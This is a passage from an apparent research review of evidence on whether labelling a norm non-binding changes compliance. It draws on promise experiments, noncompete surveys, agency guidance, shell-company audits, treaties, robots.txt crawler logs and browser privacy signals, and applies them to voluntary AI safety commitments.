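Willingness to switch fell by 20 percentage points when the dealer accepted and by another 18 when the buyer signed and paid. People became more committed as the deal progressed, whereas legal theory would suggest a single large drop at acceptance, when a contract normally begins. Far fewer people were willing to back out after acceptance than before it, even though people thought backing out was hardly more wrong at that point. Part of the last drop may be due to the inconvenience of getting a refund after paying.

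The other side's preparations also matter. In a further study of 101 people, 84% would have abandoned a private seller to save $300 on a similar car. That fell to 70% if the seller had taken down his "For Sale" sign and had the car cleaned for this particular buyer, although the difference was only marginally significant. Beswick (2016), in *Harvard Law School's Private Law Workshop*, describes a study of some 780 people by Mischkowski, Stone and Stremitzer that separated the effect of promising from the effect of being relied on. People regarded a promise as binding in itself, and they also felt bound when someone else had relied on them. Neither effect depended on law, and the two added up when both were present.

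A company that publishes a safety commitment may create the same kind of reliance. If a rival slows its own release because it expects the company to test first, the company lets that rival down by breaking the commitment, even if the commitment came with a disclaimer.

All these results come from people's answers about imagined situations. Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman point out that participants had no incentive to answer truthfully and may have wanted to look more moral or more savvy than they are. Those motives could inflate the effect of a promise, since participants gave up nothing by saying they would keep their word.

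### What people believe about unenforceable clauses

Job contracts offer a test with more at stake. A *noncompete* is a clause in which an employee agrees not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving. Some US states enforce these clauses, while others, including California since 1872, refuse to. Identical clauses can therefore differ in legal force from state to state, and many workers are wrong about whether theirs is enforceable.

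*Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability* (Prescott and Starr, 2024) uses a survey of 11,505 workers to study whether they believe noncompetes are enforceable. According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, about 75% of employees in states that enforce noncompetes correctly believed they were enforceable, while about 70% in states that don't enforce them wrongly believed the same. The share of workers who believed noncompetes were enforceable therefore differed by only about five percentage points between the two groups of states.

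Prescott and Starr tested whether believing a clause is enforceable affects workers' conduct by giving workers randomly assigned information about the law. If they had only compared workers who think their clause is enforceable with workers who do not, an effect of caution could have looked like an effect of belief, because cautious people may both expect the worst from a contract and avoid changing jobs. Randomly assigned information changes what workers believe but is unrelated to how cautious they were beforehand.

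The calculation, known as an *instrumental-variables* estimate, divides the change in behaviour by the change in belief:

effect of belief = (change in behaviour due to the information) ÷ (change in belief due to the information)

If, for example, the information reduced the share of workers who think their clause is enforceable by 30 percentage points, and the share who would let it influence a decision about a competitor's job by 18 points, then believing the clause enforceable would make a worker 60 points more likely to let it influence the decision (18/30 = 0.6). A 2020 draft of the paper reports an estimate of that size. In the same draft, between 12% and 25% of workers would still let the clause influence them although they thought enforcement unlikely.

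A 60-point effect is very large, but the method assumes that the information affects behaviour only by changing beliefs about enforceability. If learning that courts reject the clause also makes workers think it unfair, the estimate includes that reaction. The estimate also covers only workers whose beliefs the information changed, and it measures what they expect to do. The published version concludes more cautiously that mistaken beliefs "likely" cause employees to pass up better jobs, and that an unenforceable clause still appears to have some influence on the decision after those beliefs are corrected.

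Here, telling people that a text is not binding makes them less willing to comply, which is the opposite of what Hoffman and Eigen found. Enforcement probably explains the difference. Nobody in their experiment faced a penalty, so the disclaimer changed only the label. A worker who learns that a noncompete is unenforceable also learns that a lawsuit is unlikely to succeed. Prescott and Starr found that workers who wrongly believed their noncompete was enforceable also thought their employer more likely to sue. The 60 points therefore reflect fear of a lawsuit as well as any sense of obligation.

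The 12–25% is a rough estimate of what remains once most of that fear has gone. It might reflect reluctance to break a promise, worry about one's reputation, or lingering fear, since defending against even a hopeless lawsuit costs money.

A contract term that is wrongly presented as binding can evidently influence conduct for years. Workers who think they cannot join a competitor look less hard for jobs there, so they have fewer chances to learn that they are wrong. Employers can also sustain the mistaken belief with reminders. According to Jotwell, among similar employees with offers from competitors, employers had reminded 71% of those with an unenforceable noncompete about it, compared with 32–34% in the comparison groups.

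In *Clause and Effect*, Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr measured people's actual behavior rather than their expectations. They worked with two competing finance firms that made about 14,000 job offers to freelance recruiters, and randomly varied whether the contract contained a noncompete, how prominent it was and how long it lasted. Removing the clause increased movement between the firms by 36–52% and raised workers' total earnings from the two firms by 12–17%.

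The experiment removed the whole clause, including its requirements, so it cannot isolate the effect of calling the same clause non-binding. It does show that the clause affected conduct, even though many of the workers apparently did not know about it until the firms contacted them after the job. Cowgill and colleagues explain the results with a model of inattention and uncertainty about enforcement. Under that model, a sentence about legal status matters mostly when somebody draws attention to it. A disclaimer on page two of a safety standard may have no effect until a manager asks whether the company has to follow the standard.

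Actual legal force also matters. In *The Labor Market Effects of Legal Restrictions on Worker Mobility*, Johnson, Lavetti and Lipsitz (2025) find that making noncompetes more enforceable reduces workers' earnings and their movement between jobs, especially among the workers most likely to sign them. Workers' beliefs probably explain little of this. Even if a complete change of belief changed behaviour by 60 points, a five-point difference in beliefs would change it by only three. Employers' decisions are a plausible explanation for the rest, because a company that wants to hire a competitor's employee can ask a lawyer whether the clause is enforceable and hire someone else if it is.

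### Rules without a deterrent penalty

Experiments on rules usually use the *public-goods game*. Four players might each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common pot. Each token in the pot gives every player 0.4 tokens, including the one who contributed it. If everyone contributes everything, each ends up with 32 tokens. But a player gets back only 0.4 of each token they contribute, so each does better by contributing nothing. A fine of more than 0.6 tokens for each token kept would make contributing the selfish choice. Experimenters can set a smaller fine, such as 0.2, to test whether a rule works when its penalty is too small to deter a selfish player.

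Feld and Tyran (2005), in *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non-Deterrent*, compared games with no law, "severe law" with fines large enough to deter, and "mild law" with fines too small to deter. Mild law did not achieve compliance when the experimenters imposed it, but compliance was much better when players chose it by vote. The vote led players to expect cooperation from each other, and people tended to obey the law if they expected many others to obey.

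The failure of the imposed version counts against a simple theory of obligation. The rule carried a penalty, which is about as explicit as legal status gets in a laboratory, but players did not comply when the penalty was too weak to deter them and they had not voted on the rule. The coordination theories better explain why the chosen version succeeded, since choosing the rule changed players' beliefs about each other.

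Selection could account for part of the second result, because a group that votes for a rule probably contains more people who were willing to cooperate anyway. But taking part probably has some effect of its own. Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman describe another of Eigen's experiments, in which he gave some people a minimal, essentially meaningless role in negotiating the terms of a real online contract and gave others none. Those who took part were more likely to do what the contract required and to call it fair. Developers may therefore be more likely to follow a voluntary standard they helped to write than an agency's guidance, whatever each document states about its legal status.

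Other work gives more support to the idea that obligations change behaviour. Hoeft and colleagues cite several laboratory experiments in which stating an obligation made people more cooperative, including public-goods games by Galbiati and Vertova (2008). In those games, people contributed more when the stated minimum was higher, even though the incentives were the same, but cooperation still declined over time. In a public-goods game by Silverman and colleagues (2014), players did not know how contributions turned into benefits. They contributed more when an authority's reasons for contributing were combined with a punishment too small to act as a deterrent. Funk (2007) studied Swiss cantons where voting was a legal duty with only a symbolic fine. Turnout fell where cantons abolished the duty, even though almost nobody can have been voting to avoid the fine.

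The experiment by Hoeft and colleagues, discussed earlier as a test of Raz's theory, shows in the most detail how people respond to a request they know they may refuse. In 2017 they recruited 784 US residents online to choose between options A and B. Option A paid the chooser 6 tokens and option B paid 5, with each token worth 10 cents. A coin toss determined what each option paid a second person, and the chooser could look up the result before deciding. The chooser's payoff comes first in each cell.

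| | Interests conflict | Interests agree |
|---|---|---|
| **Option A** | 6, 1 | 6, 5 |
| **Option B** | 5, 5 | 5, 1 |

Some participants saw no request, while others read a request to choose A or a request to choose B. Neither request came with a reason or a threat of a penalty. The share of participants who looked up the second person's payoff was 32% without a request and 25% with either request.

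Among people who did not look, 86% chose A when there was no request, 97% when asked to choose A, and 35% when asked to choose B. Someone who does not know how the coin landed has no reason to think B is kinder, because the second person gets 3 tokens on average either way. So roughly half of these participants gave up 10 cents for no expected benefit to anyone, apparently because a researcher had asked. Even among people who looked and saw that B would leave both players worse off, a request for B increased the share choosing it by 18 percentage points.

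Participants decided whether to look, so these differences are partly between self-selected groups. The reduction in looking was modest, and the researchers had not preregistered their hypotheses. The equal reduction under both requests is weak evidence for Raz's idea that people follow a norm regardless of its content, because the experiment had only about a 50% chance of detecting a difference between the requests.

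More important for judging the effect of a disclaimer, no participant was told that the request was binding. The results therefore show that an explicitly optional norm can have considerable influence, but not how much more influence an obligation would have had. Hoeft and colleagues expect real legal norms to have stronger effects because legislators have more legitimacy than researchers and do not usually remind people that they may refuse. That is a reasonable guess, but the result for the imposed law in Feld and Tyran's experiment gives reason to doubt it.

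### From individuals to companies with lawyers

AI companies differ from these participants in ways that could make a safety standard's legal status matter more or less to whether they comply.

Companies should know the law better than workers do. Most workers with an unenforceable noncompete mistakenly believe it is enforceable. A large developer has lawyers who can read a standard's disclaimer and work out what duties remain, so a mistaken belief that a voluntary framework is compulsory should not last long there. Small developers without a legal department may be more like the workers. A company that knows the law can also exploit readers who wrongly take a text to be binding. The Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, cites a 2019 study by Colvin and Shierholz in which 29.3% of California firms used noncompetes for all their workers, although no court there would enforce them. Some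 of those firms may just have copied a standard form.

The sums also differ greatly, since participants typically gave up a dollar or less, while testing a model can cost millions. Hoeft and colleagues cite research in which people divided money in much the same way whether the stakes were low or high. Yet in their own experiment, charging one cent to look up the other person's payoff reduced the share who looked from 37% to 18%. A motive strong enough to make someone give up 10 cents may have little effect when complying would delay a product launch. Experiments with higher stakes for individuals would help only up to a point, because no research budget can match the sums a company has at stake.

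Responsibility is also spread across more people in a company than in an experiment, where a participant who breaks a promise has personally let someone down. One executive may sign the company's commitment, another may cut the testing budget, and the engineers who skip a test may never have seen the text. Hoeft and colleagues point to research suggesting that people behave more selfishly when it is unclear who caused the harm. The reluctance to break one's word that kept most of Hoffman and Eigen's participants honest should therefore be weaker in a company, and voluntary commitments rely on that reluctance more than laws do.

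Lawyers may widen the gap further. Eigen argues that they keep using terms and conditions partly out of habit and partly to protect themselves, since a client can hardly blame them for doing what every other lawyer does. The same caution would lead an in-house lawyer to insist on compliance with a binding rule even if the likely fine were trivial, because they could lose their job for approving a violation. If a disclaimer says the rule is not binding, the lawyer no longer has that worry, and the decision passes to people who think about budgets and release dates. This would make companies more sensitive to legal status than individuals are, for reasons that have little to do with feeling obliged. None of these experiments tests this explanation. Field experiments on firms are rare, although one approached firms that set up shell companies to see whether they followed international standards.

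Some findings should carry over better, because much safety work depends on what individual engineers do when nobody is checking. Eigen's poll suggests that they may respond better to trust or a personal promise than to a form they must accept. It is uncertain how far that holds for professionals with careers at stake, since his participants were anonymous and would never deal with the researchers again.

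The public's reaction to a broken commitment is even closer to what the questionnaires measured. AI companies are judged by journalists, customers and prospective employees, most of whom are not contract lawyers. If they regard a promise as binding in itself, as the people in Mischkowski, Stone and Stremitzer's study did, a company that signs a voluntary code and ignores it will seem to have broken its word. Calling the code non-binding might protect the company in court but do little for its reputation. The risk to its reputation protects the public only if outsiders can tell whether the company complied, and it is much harder for them to find out that a company skipped a test than that it signed the code.

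## Soft law from international bodies and government agencies

For decades, government agencies and international bodies have issued norms for firms and states and labelled them non-binding. Researchers have studied these norms through interviews, undercover tests, and comparisons between states that made a commitment and states that did not.

### Guidance with a disclaimer on its face

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new drugs and medical devices. Statutes and regulations bind them, but much of what the agency expects, such as how to design a clinical trial, appears only in guidance documents. These have the heading "Contains Nonbinding Recommendations" and a standard paragraph explaining that readers may take another approach if it satisfies the law. The FDA's guidance on medical devices that use AI has the same heading.

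*Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019), by Yale law professor Parrillo, draws on interviews with 135 people in eight fields of US regulation about how firms respond to non-binding agency guidance. Nearly half of the interviewees worked in industry and about a quarter in the agencies. Many of the firms they described had no practical choice but to follow the guidance.

Firms face the strongest pressure to follow guidance under *pre-approval*, where they need an agency's consent before they can sell a product or receive a payment. A former senior FDA official's two rules for getting a drug approved were to find out what the FDA wants, and then to do it and not argue. The studies behind an application can cost $100 million, and a company that departs from the guidance may not learn whether the agency accepts its method until it has spent the money. Another former official said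 that when a company asks to do things differently, FDA staff often reply that it can, "but it will be a review issue". Companies seeking approval almost always follow even draft guidance, which the agency has not yet adopted. Two critics of the industry at Public Citizen, a consumer group, agreed that the FDA has great leverage before approval and saw serious compliance problems only afterwards.

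Pesticide regulation allows a rough comparison of how companies respond to non-binding requests when the pressure to comply changes. A manufacturer has to register a new pesticide with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and it follows the agency's non-binding guidance on safety studies to get the registration. Most registrations are permanent, and the EPA can cancel one only through a lengthy proceeding. According to an EPA official, a manufacturer that already has its registration can answer a further request with "thanks, we're not interested". The later requests may also be less reasonable, but the obvious difference is that the agency no longer has a registration to withhold.

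A delay in approval can matter as much as a refusal. Carmakers cannot ship a new model until the EPA certifies its emissions, and a delay of a year or two lets a competitor get ahead, so they do what the agency asks. A paper mill also needs an EPA permit, but its old permit remains valid while the agency considers the renewal. One former EPA official told Parrillo that mills push back in a way carmakers do not.

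Firms also follow guidance for three reasons unrelated to pre-approval. A firm under constant inspection will eventually break some rule, and it wants the agency's goodwill when that happens. Many firms now employ compliance officers, whose training and career prospects encourage them to stay on good terms with regulators. In those firms, a disclaimer may not pass the decision to budget-minded managers after all. And a firm may fear an enforcement case even if it expects to win, because the case itself is expensive. In the economic account of compliance, the expected penalty *pF* therefore does not fall to zero when an agency calls its guidance non-binding, because the agency can still withhold goodwill or bring an expensive case.

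Parrillo's interviewees thought firms were less likely to follow guidance where these pressures were mostly weak or absent. His examples are workplace safety outside large firms, Federal Trade Commission consumer protection, financial regulation of most non-bank companies, and water pollution enforcement against firms that never applied for a permit. Guidance is officially non-binding in these fields too, so the label cannot explain why firms comply more with FDA guidance.

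US law does not generally require AI developers to get approval before releasing a model. The Federal Trade Commission mostly acts after a release, so its guidance on AI would probably have limited influence. The White House's 2026 voluntary framework could have much more influence if developers believe that the government can delay a release.

Parrillo relied on what knowledgeable people told him rather than measuring compliance, and he had no binding rules with the same content for comparison. His study is good evidence that firms can follow a norm almost without exception despite a disclaimer, but it does not show how much better they would follow a binding version in fields where agencies have little leverage.

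### Who reads the disclaimer

Agencies say their guidance is non-binding partly to satisfy judges. Before an agency can bind the public, it must normally publish a proposed regulation and consider comments on it. Guidance is exempt from that procedure, but a court can strike it down if it is in effect a regulation. Judges mostly examine the wording, such as whether the agency wrote "shall" where it should have written "may". A former director of civil enforcement at the EPA told Parrillo that the agency's lawyers know to put in boilerplate, which will usually satisfy a court. If every document carries the same disclaimer, a company can't tell from it how seriously the agency takes any particular one.

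In October 2019 President Trump issued two executive orders to give non-binding status more practical effect. One required agencies to put their guidance in a searchable online database. Their websites also had to note that guidance documents "lack the force and effect of law", according to a summary by AMWA, an association of large water utilities. The other order barred agencies from treating a departure from guidance as a violation in itself. The administration warned that even guidance with a disclaimer "may carry the implicit threat of enforcement action", Federal News Network reported.

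President Biden revoked the database order on his first day in office in January 2021. *Restoring Good Guidance Practices*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that supported the order, objects that agencies can use guidance to bind the public without adequate notice. Trump revoked Biden's revocation in January 2025, in an energy order reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025). Cancelling a revocation does not automatically restore the original order, so disclaimers in 2026 depend largely on agencies' own rules and their wish to satisfy the courts. The FDA's label predates all of these orders and has stayed in place throughout. In April 2026 the bank regulators promised not to criticise departures from their guidance, which goes further than the 2019 website notice.

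No published study appears to have measured whether firms followed guidance less after agencies posted the notices. Haeder and Yackee (2020) discuss the order in *Policies that Bind?* alongside a survey on 41 FDA policies, 21 of which the agency had issued as guidance, and conclude that the subject needs more quantitative research. A simple before-and-after comparison would be weak evidence because agencies had to publish their databases by the end of February 2020, just before the pandemic disrupted both firms and regulators, and because many of the documents already had disclaimers. Comparing agencies that kept their guidance rules after 2021 with agencies that dropped them would be more promising, although the agencies that kept them may already have been more flexible.

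### Asking for an anonymous company

Better data on conduct come from a study of firms that set up companies for other people. Some of these are *shell companies*, which have no real business but can hold money and property, so criminals use them to hide who owns those assets. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that the G7 founded in 1989, recommends that governments require the firms that set up companies to identify the real owner.

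FATF's recommendations are soft law, but governments have written many of them into national law, and the UN Security Council has endorsed them. A firm that ignores a recommendation may therefore also be breaking a binding national rule.

In *Causes of Noncompliance with International Law*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2015) posed as consultants who wanted a confidential company and emailed 1,793 firms in 177 countries and another 1,722 in the United States. They randomly varied what the emails mentioned, and a reference to international law had no significant effect. Firms offered an anonymous company less often when the email suggested a risk of terrorism or, in the United States, mentioned the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority. But both messages also made firms less likely to ask for the required documents, so they did not increase compliance in the strict sense.

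*Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) reports a related test that separates the standard from the threat of a penalty. In 2011 and 2012, the researchers sent 2,161 emails to 1,639 firms in 176 countries, asking which identity documents each firm would need. The control version did not mention any standard. A second version said that FATF requires identification, a third added that legal penalties may follow a violation, and a fourth added that most countries have signed on and that reputable businessmen want to do the right thing. The researchers counted a firm as fully compliant if it asked for certified photo identification.

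| Response | No standard mentioned | FATF standard | Standard and penalties | Standard and appeal to norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for certified photo ID | 19.5% | 16.8% | 16.4% | 16.0% |
| Asked for uncertified photo ID | 16.7% | 16.2% | 20.0% | 14.1% |
| Asked for no photo ID | 8.4% | 8.1% | 7.4% | 9.8% |
| Refused the business | 10.7% | 9.5% | 7.7% | 10.1% |
| Did not reply | 44.8% | 49.5% | 48.6% | 50.0% |
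| Emails sent | 1,057 | 370 | 366 | 368 |

None of the three messages increased full compliance. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that mentioning the standard changed compliance by between −7 and +2 percentage points (95% confidence interval), so a large improvement is unlikely.

In tax havens, the warning about penalties cut full compliance from 39.8% to 23.6%. But more firms also failed to reply, and Allred and colleagues suspect that the law-abiding ones ignored a customer who seemed risky. A firm that doesn't reply also doesn't provide a criminal with an anonymous company, so the fall in full compliance probably overstates any harm.

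The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of a non-binding label, because the firms were not told in any email whether the standard was binding. It tested whether a reminder of the standard or its penalties changes conduct, and the reminder was unusual because in all three messages it came from a customer who then said he would rather not provide personal details. A stranger's remark about penalties also doesn't make an inspection more likely. The legal status of a norm can hardly affect firms that have never heard of it, and in a later survey roughly 70% of the firms did not know about the international standards.

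The differences between countries are more revealing. Across all versions of the email, 36.5% of firms in tax havens complied fully, compared with 13–14% in the OECD and 9.6% in developing countries. The OECD is a group of mostly rich countries that includes most of the governments that created the standard. Tax havens had more to lose from ignoring it, since they depend on the incorporation business and FATF could blacklist them. The comparison between countries is not randomized, and firms in tax havens may simply have more experience with foreign clients. Still, the pattern fits Parrillo's account, in which a norm's influence depends on what happens to those who ignore it.

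Tightening the law did not clearly help either. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compared the original study with a repeat in 2020–21, after a decade in which many countries had adopted stricter rules. The share of emails that brought an offer requiring no identification rose from 8.7% to 10%, and the share that brought a demand for certified identification fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. These figures include many US firms, which seldom replied. Refusals rose from 10.5% to 14.5%, so some firms may have become more careful in another way. The second search also found a different set of firms, and Findley and colleagues call their conclusions tentative.

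One possible reason for the disappointing result is that nobody verified the entries in the public registers of company owners that several governments had created, even though owners had a binding duty to declare themselves. The British register, for example, listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven".

### Do commitments constrain states or screen them?

States often follow norms that have no legal force. Dinah Shelton's *Commitment and Compliance* (2000), a project of the American Society of International Law, collected case studies from environmental protection, trade and finance, human rights and arms control. One case study concerned large driftnets, which also kill dolphins and seabirds. In 1991 the UN General Assembly called for a moratorium on their use on the high seas by the end of 1992. The resolution was not binding, but Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which had the main fleets,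 agreed to stop.

The United States had threatened trade sanctions against countries that continued driftnet fishing, so the driftnet case also involved enforcement. Another of Shelton's subjects, a voluntary procedure for telling importing countries about hazardous pesticides and chemicals, became a binding treaty in 1998. Like SALT II, the project's cases cannot show how much binding force would add, because few of the norms had a binding counterpart for comparison. The contributors also chose norms that mattered enough to study.

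Political scientists have tried to estimate that addition statistically. Their best-known dispute concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty, which bars members from restricting payments for imports and other current transactions without the Fund's approval. Members could choose when to accept this duty, and until then they could keep existing restrictions under a transitional arrangement. In 2000, Beth Simmons found that countries that had accepted Article VIII imposed fewer restrictions than those that had not, and concluded that the legal commitment changed their conduct.

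Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, objected that the countries that signed Article VIII might have kept their payments open anyway. A government that intends to liberalise has less reason to avoid the commitment, and researchers cannot observe that intention. Von Stein used a statistical model that allows for hidden causes of both signing and complying, and found that the commitment had little effect of its own. Article VIII mostly screened for countries that were already likely to comply.

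Replying to von Stein in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) argue that a treaty can both screen countries and constrain them. A country may join because it already favours open payments, and the commitment may later stop it from imposing restrictions in a crisis. Evidence of screening therefore doesn't rule out a constraint. They also criticise von Stein's method for relying on strong assumptions about how hidden causes are distributed. When they compared countries that accepted Article VIII with otherwise similar countries that did not, they found an effect close to Simmons's original estimate.

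Neither method fully solves the problem. Matching similar countries accounts only for measured differences, so a government's unrecorded intentions can still distort the result. Von Stein's model tries to account for those intentions but depends on assumptions that nobody can check directly. In 2009, Grieco, Gelpi and Warren instead studied what happened when a country's government changed after it had accepted Article VIII. They found that the commitment still held back new restrictions when the new government was less inclined towards open markets. That supports Simmons, since the later government had not chosen the commitment, although voters in countries that sign may also elect different kinds of successors.

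The dispute is about joining a binding commitment, and every country in the comparison group had declined that duty, so it bears more on membership than on labels. Researchers still disagree about how far selection explains compliance with a treaty, despite decades of data. A year or two of scores for a dozen AI companies will not show how far it explains compliance with voluntary codes.

Legal status can affect who joins. Böhmelt and Butkutė (2017), in *The Self-Selection of Democracies into Treaty Design*, argue that democratic leaders face worse consequences at home for breaking an environmental agreement, especially a legally binding one. Leaders who foresee this should be warier of joining. A non-binding label could therefore attract the participants who take binding duties seriously, which would make the members look more reliable than the label suggests.

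### The UN's norms for cyberspace

In 2015 a UN group of government experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on 11 norms for how states should behave in cyberspace, which the group described as "voluntary, non-binding". Under these norms, for instance, states should not damage other countries' critical infrastructure or attack the teams that respond to computer emergencies. The General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the group's report.

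In December 2015, a cyberattack cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. The US and British governments later blamed Russian military intelligence, which Russia denies. Critics of voluntary cyber norms see such attacks as proof that states treat the norms as optional. Russia has long argued for a binding treaty, while the United States and its allies have preferred voluntary norms in addition to existing international law.

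A more specific objection is that the label may weaken existing duties. One of the 11 norms is that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts in cyberspace. The International Court of Justice had recognised a similar duty in 1949, in a case about naval mines off Albania. A government could read the 2015 text as evidence that this duty is only voluntary where computers are involved. Britain did so in a 2021 statement on how international law applies to cyberspace, which cited the fact that states had called the norm non-binding as a sign that no specific legal rule had yet formed.

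Defenders of the phrase reply that there would have been no agreement without it. The next group of experts tried to say more about how binding law applies to cyberattacks and broke up in 2017 without a consensus report. In 2021 a working group open to every UN member agreed that the voluntary norms do not replace or alter states' legal obligations. That clarification answers the legal objection in principle, but the British statement came out a few months later.

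The British argument is unusually direct evidence that a non-binding label can affect a government's view of the law. It is much harder to establish whether the label led to more attacks, because states conceal their operations, so nobody can calculate a compliance rate, and no binding version of the norms exists for comparison. The norm on critical infrastructure also covers only conduct that already violates a state's obligations under international law, so whoever broke it in Ukraine was breaking binding law too.

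## Measured compliance with voluntary and mandatory technical standards

Compliance with some technical standards is easier to count than compliance with the UN's cyber norms, because outsiders can see whether websites and manufacturers follow the standards. The robots.txt file, which tells automated programs which web pages to avoid, has been voluntary for three decades. Web browsers first offered a privacy signal that websites were free to ignore, and later one that California law requires websites to honour. Britain published a voluntary code for makers of internet-connected devices in 2018 and made part of it law in 2024.

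### Crawlers and robots.txt

A crawler is a program that moves from link to link and downloads web pages. Search engines use crawlers to build their indexes, and AI companies use them to collect training data and look up current information. Since 1994, website owners have been able to give crawlers instructions in a text file called robots.txt:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/

User-agent: ExampleBot
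Disallow: /
```

Under the rules in this file, ExampleBot should stay out of the whole site, and every other crawler should avoid pages whose address begins with /drafts/. A crawler uses the group of rules under its own name, or the group with the asterisk if it finds none. The file does not block anything, so it works only if the crawler reads it and follows the rules.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, published a formal version of the robots.txt protocol in 2022. Koster, Illyes and colleagues, in *RFC 9309*, write that crawlers are "requested to honor" the rules, which "are not a form of access authorization". They also write that a crawler that has downloaded the file "MUST follow the parseable rules". A capitalised MUST in an IETF standard defines what a program has to do to conform to it, but nobody has a legal duty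 to conform. The drafters softened the introduction shortly before publication. In June 2022, IETF's *Internet-Draft REP* (2022) still said crawlers were "expected to obey" the rules. The new wording probably changed little, since most operators had decided long before whether to respect the file.

To measure how often bots obey robots.txt files, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, collected 40 days of traffic logs from 36 websites run by Duke University and analysed 130 bots that declared who they were. On one busy site, they also changed the robots.txt file every two weeks. The original file blocked bots from only three minor addresses. The second asked bots to wait 30 seconds between requests, the third restricted most bots to one part of the site, and the last banned most bots altogether. The last two versions exempted Googlebot and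 seven other bots. The table gives the share of bots' behaviour that obeyed each rule, for some of the study's categories.

| Type of bot | 30-second wait | One part of the site only | Full ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| AI data scrapers | 56% | 35% | 77% |
| AI search crawlers | 90% | 67% | 35% |
| Search engine crawlers | 78% | 37% | 19% |
| Browsers run by scripts | 4% | 28% | 1% |
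| All bots in the study | 62% | 31% | 26% |

Average compliance fell as the rules became stricter. All versions of the rules were equally non-binding, so legal status cannot explain the fall.

The mild rule, which asked bots to wait 30 seconds between requests, had the highest compliance rate but changed their behaviour the least. Many bots already waited that long. Kim and colleagues also compared each bot with its own behaviour under the original file, and listed the results for 27 bots. Compliance rose significantly for six of them under the 30-second rule and for twelve under the full ban. One of the six, a crawler from the marketing company BrightEdge, never opened the file during that test, so something else must have caused its improvement. The overall averages also give more weight to bots that make more requests, so a bot that ignores the ban and downloads thousands of pages counts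 for much more than one that reads the file and leaves.

Operators' public promises predicted their bots' behavior fairly well. Of the 28 bots that Kim and colleagues list individually, 18 belong to operators that promise to respect robots.txt. Under the full ban, 11 of those 18 had compliance rates above 90%. The other seven were below 40%, as were all ten bots whose operators had made no known promise. OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to respect robots.txt, and their data-collection bots, GPTBot and ClaudeBot, obeyed the ban completely. ByteDance's Bytespider, for which there was no known promise, had a compliance rate of 3%.

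This fits the experiments in which a promise influenced people whether or not it was legally binding, but a selection effect could explain it equally well. Some of the apparently broken promises may be disagreements about the rules. Apple promises to respect robots.txt, but Applebot's compliance rate under the ban was only 4%. Apple's documentation says Applebot follows the rules for Googlebot if a file names Googlebot but not Applebot, and the experimental file allowed Googlebot.

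During the full ban, 15 of the 47 bots that Kim and colleagues checked did not open robots.txt, so they did not read the rules. On three other sites, fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers opened it at least once in every seven-day period, although under RFC 9309 crawlers should not normally rely on a copy more than 24 hours old. Bots using another bot's name explain little of the non-compliance. For example, only 33 of the 9,103 requests made in Googlebot's name came from suspicious networks.

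Robots.txt shows that a norm without legal force can change what some large companies do, even when complying means giving up data they want. It has no binding counterpart, so it cannot show how many more companies would obey a law.

### Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

Browser privacy signals come closer to that comparison. Do Not Track, which privacy advocates proposed in 2007, is a browser setting that adds a short line to every request sent to a website, asking the site and the advertising companies on it not to track the user. The sites and companies were free to ignore it.

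*Privacy Preference Signals* (Hils, Woods and Böhme, 2021) describes how the effort to standardise the Do Not Track (DNT) signal failed. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, formed a working group in 2011. The advertising industry's trade body left after Microsoft announced that its browser would send the signal by default. The group closed in 2019, and W3C published *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* as a "Note" instead of a full standard. Only nine companies had publicly said they supported DNT.

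Global Privacy Control, which appeared in draft in October 2020, is technically almost the same. The main difference is that it invokes a legal right. The California Consumer Privacy Act lets residents opt out of the sale or sharing of their personal information, and the state's regulations require covered businesses to treat the signal as a valid opt-out. Like a harmonised standard under the EU AI Act, the signal gets its legal weight from legislation outside the technical text.

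Few websites promised to honour Do Not Track. *An Automated Approach to Auditing Disclosure of Third-Party Data Collection* (2018) analysed the privacy policies of 207,000 popular websites, collected in October 2017. About 7% of the policies discussed the signal, and 23% of those clearly committed to honouring it, or 1.6% of all policies. Of 25 large companies that track users across websites, two offered qualified support. One Arkansas government website's policy mentioned the Federal Trade Commission's endorsement of the signal but stated that the site did not support it.

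A site might still do more or less than it promised. *Whose Hands Are in the Finnish Cookie Jar?* (2018) counted the cookies (small files that can identify a returning visitor) that outside companies set on various websites, first with Do Not Track off and then with it on. Switching it on made no noteworthy difference, and some sites set more cookies than before. This is a rough test because cookies have uses besides tracking, but it gives no sign that many sites were complying without saying so.

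Since 2014, California law has required websites that collect personally identifying information to disclose how they respond to the Do Not Track signal, according to *Tracking Do Not Track*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, a US think tank. Three years later, 93% of the policies in the audit did not discuss the signal. The law did not cover every site in that worldwide sample, but so few policies discussed the signal that many sites probably ignored both the binding duty to disclose and the voluntary request not to track.

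Compliance with Global Privacy Control is much higher, though still below half. Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, visited 11,708 websites three times from a Los Angeles internet address. Websites that sell or share data often keep a machine-readable record of whether a user has opted out, so that advertising companies know how to treat that user. Their software read these records, sent the opt-out signal, reloaded the page and read the records again. They counted a site as compliant if all its records showed an opt-out after the reload.

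By that test, 44% of sites complied in December 2023, 43% in February 2024 and 45% in April 2024. About as many did not register the opt-out in any of their records. These rates cover only the roughly one-third of sites appearing to sell or share data that had at least one readable record. The other two-thirds may have ignored the signal or honoured it in a way the software could not detect. Some were probably too small for the law to apply.

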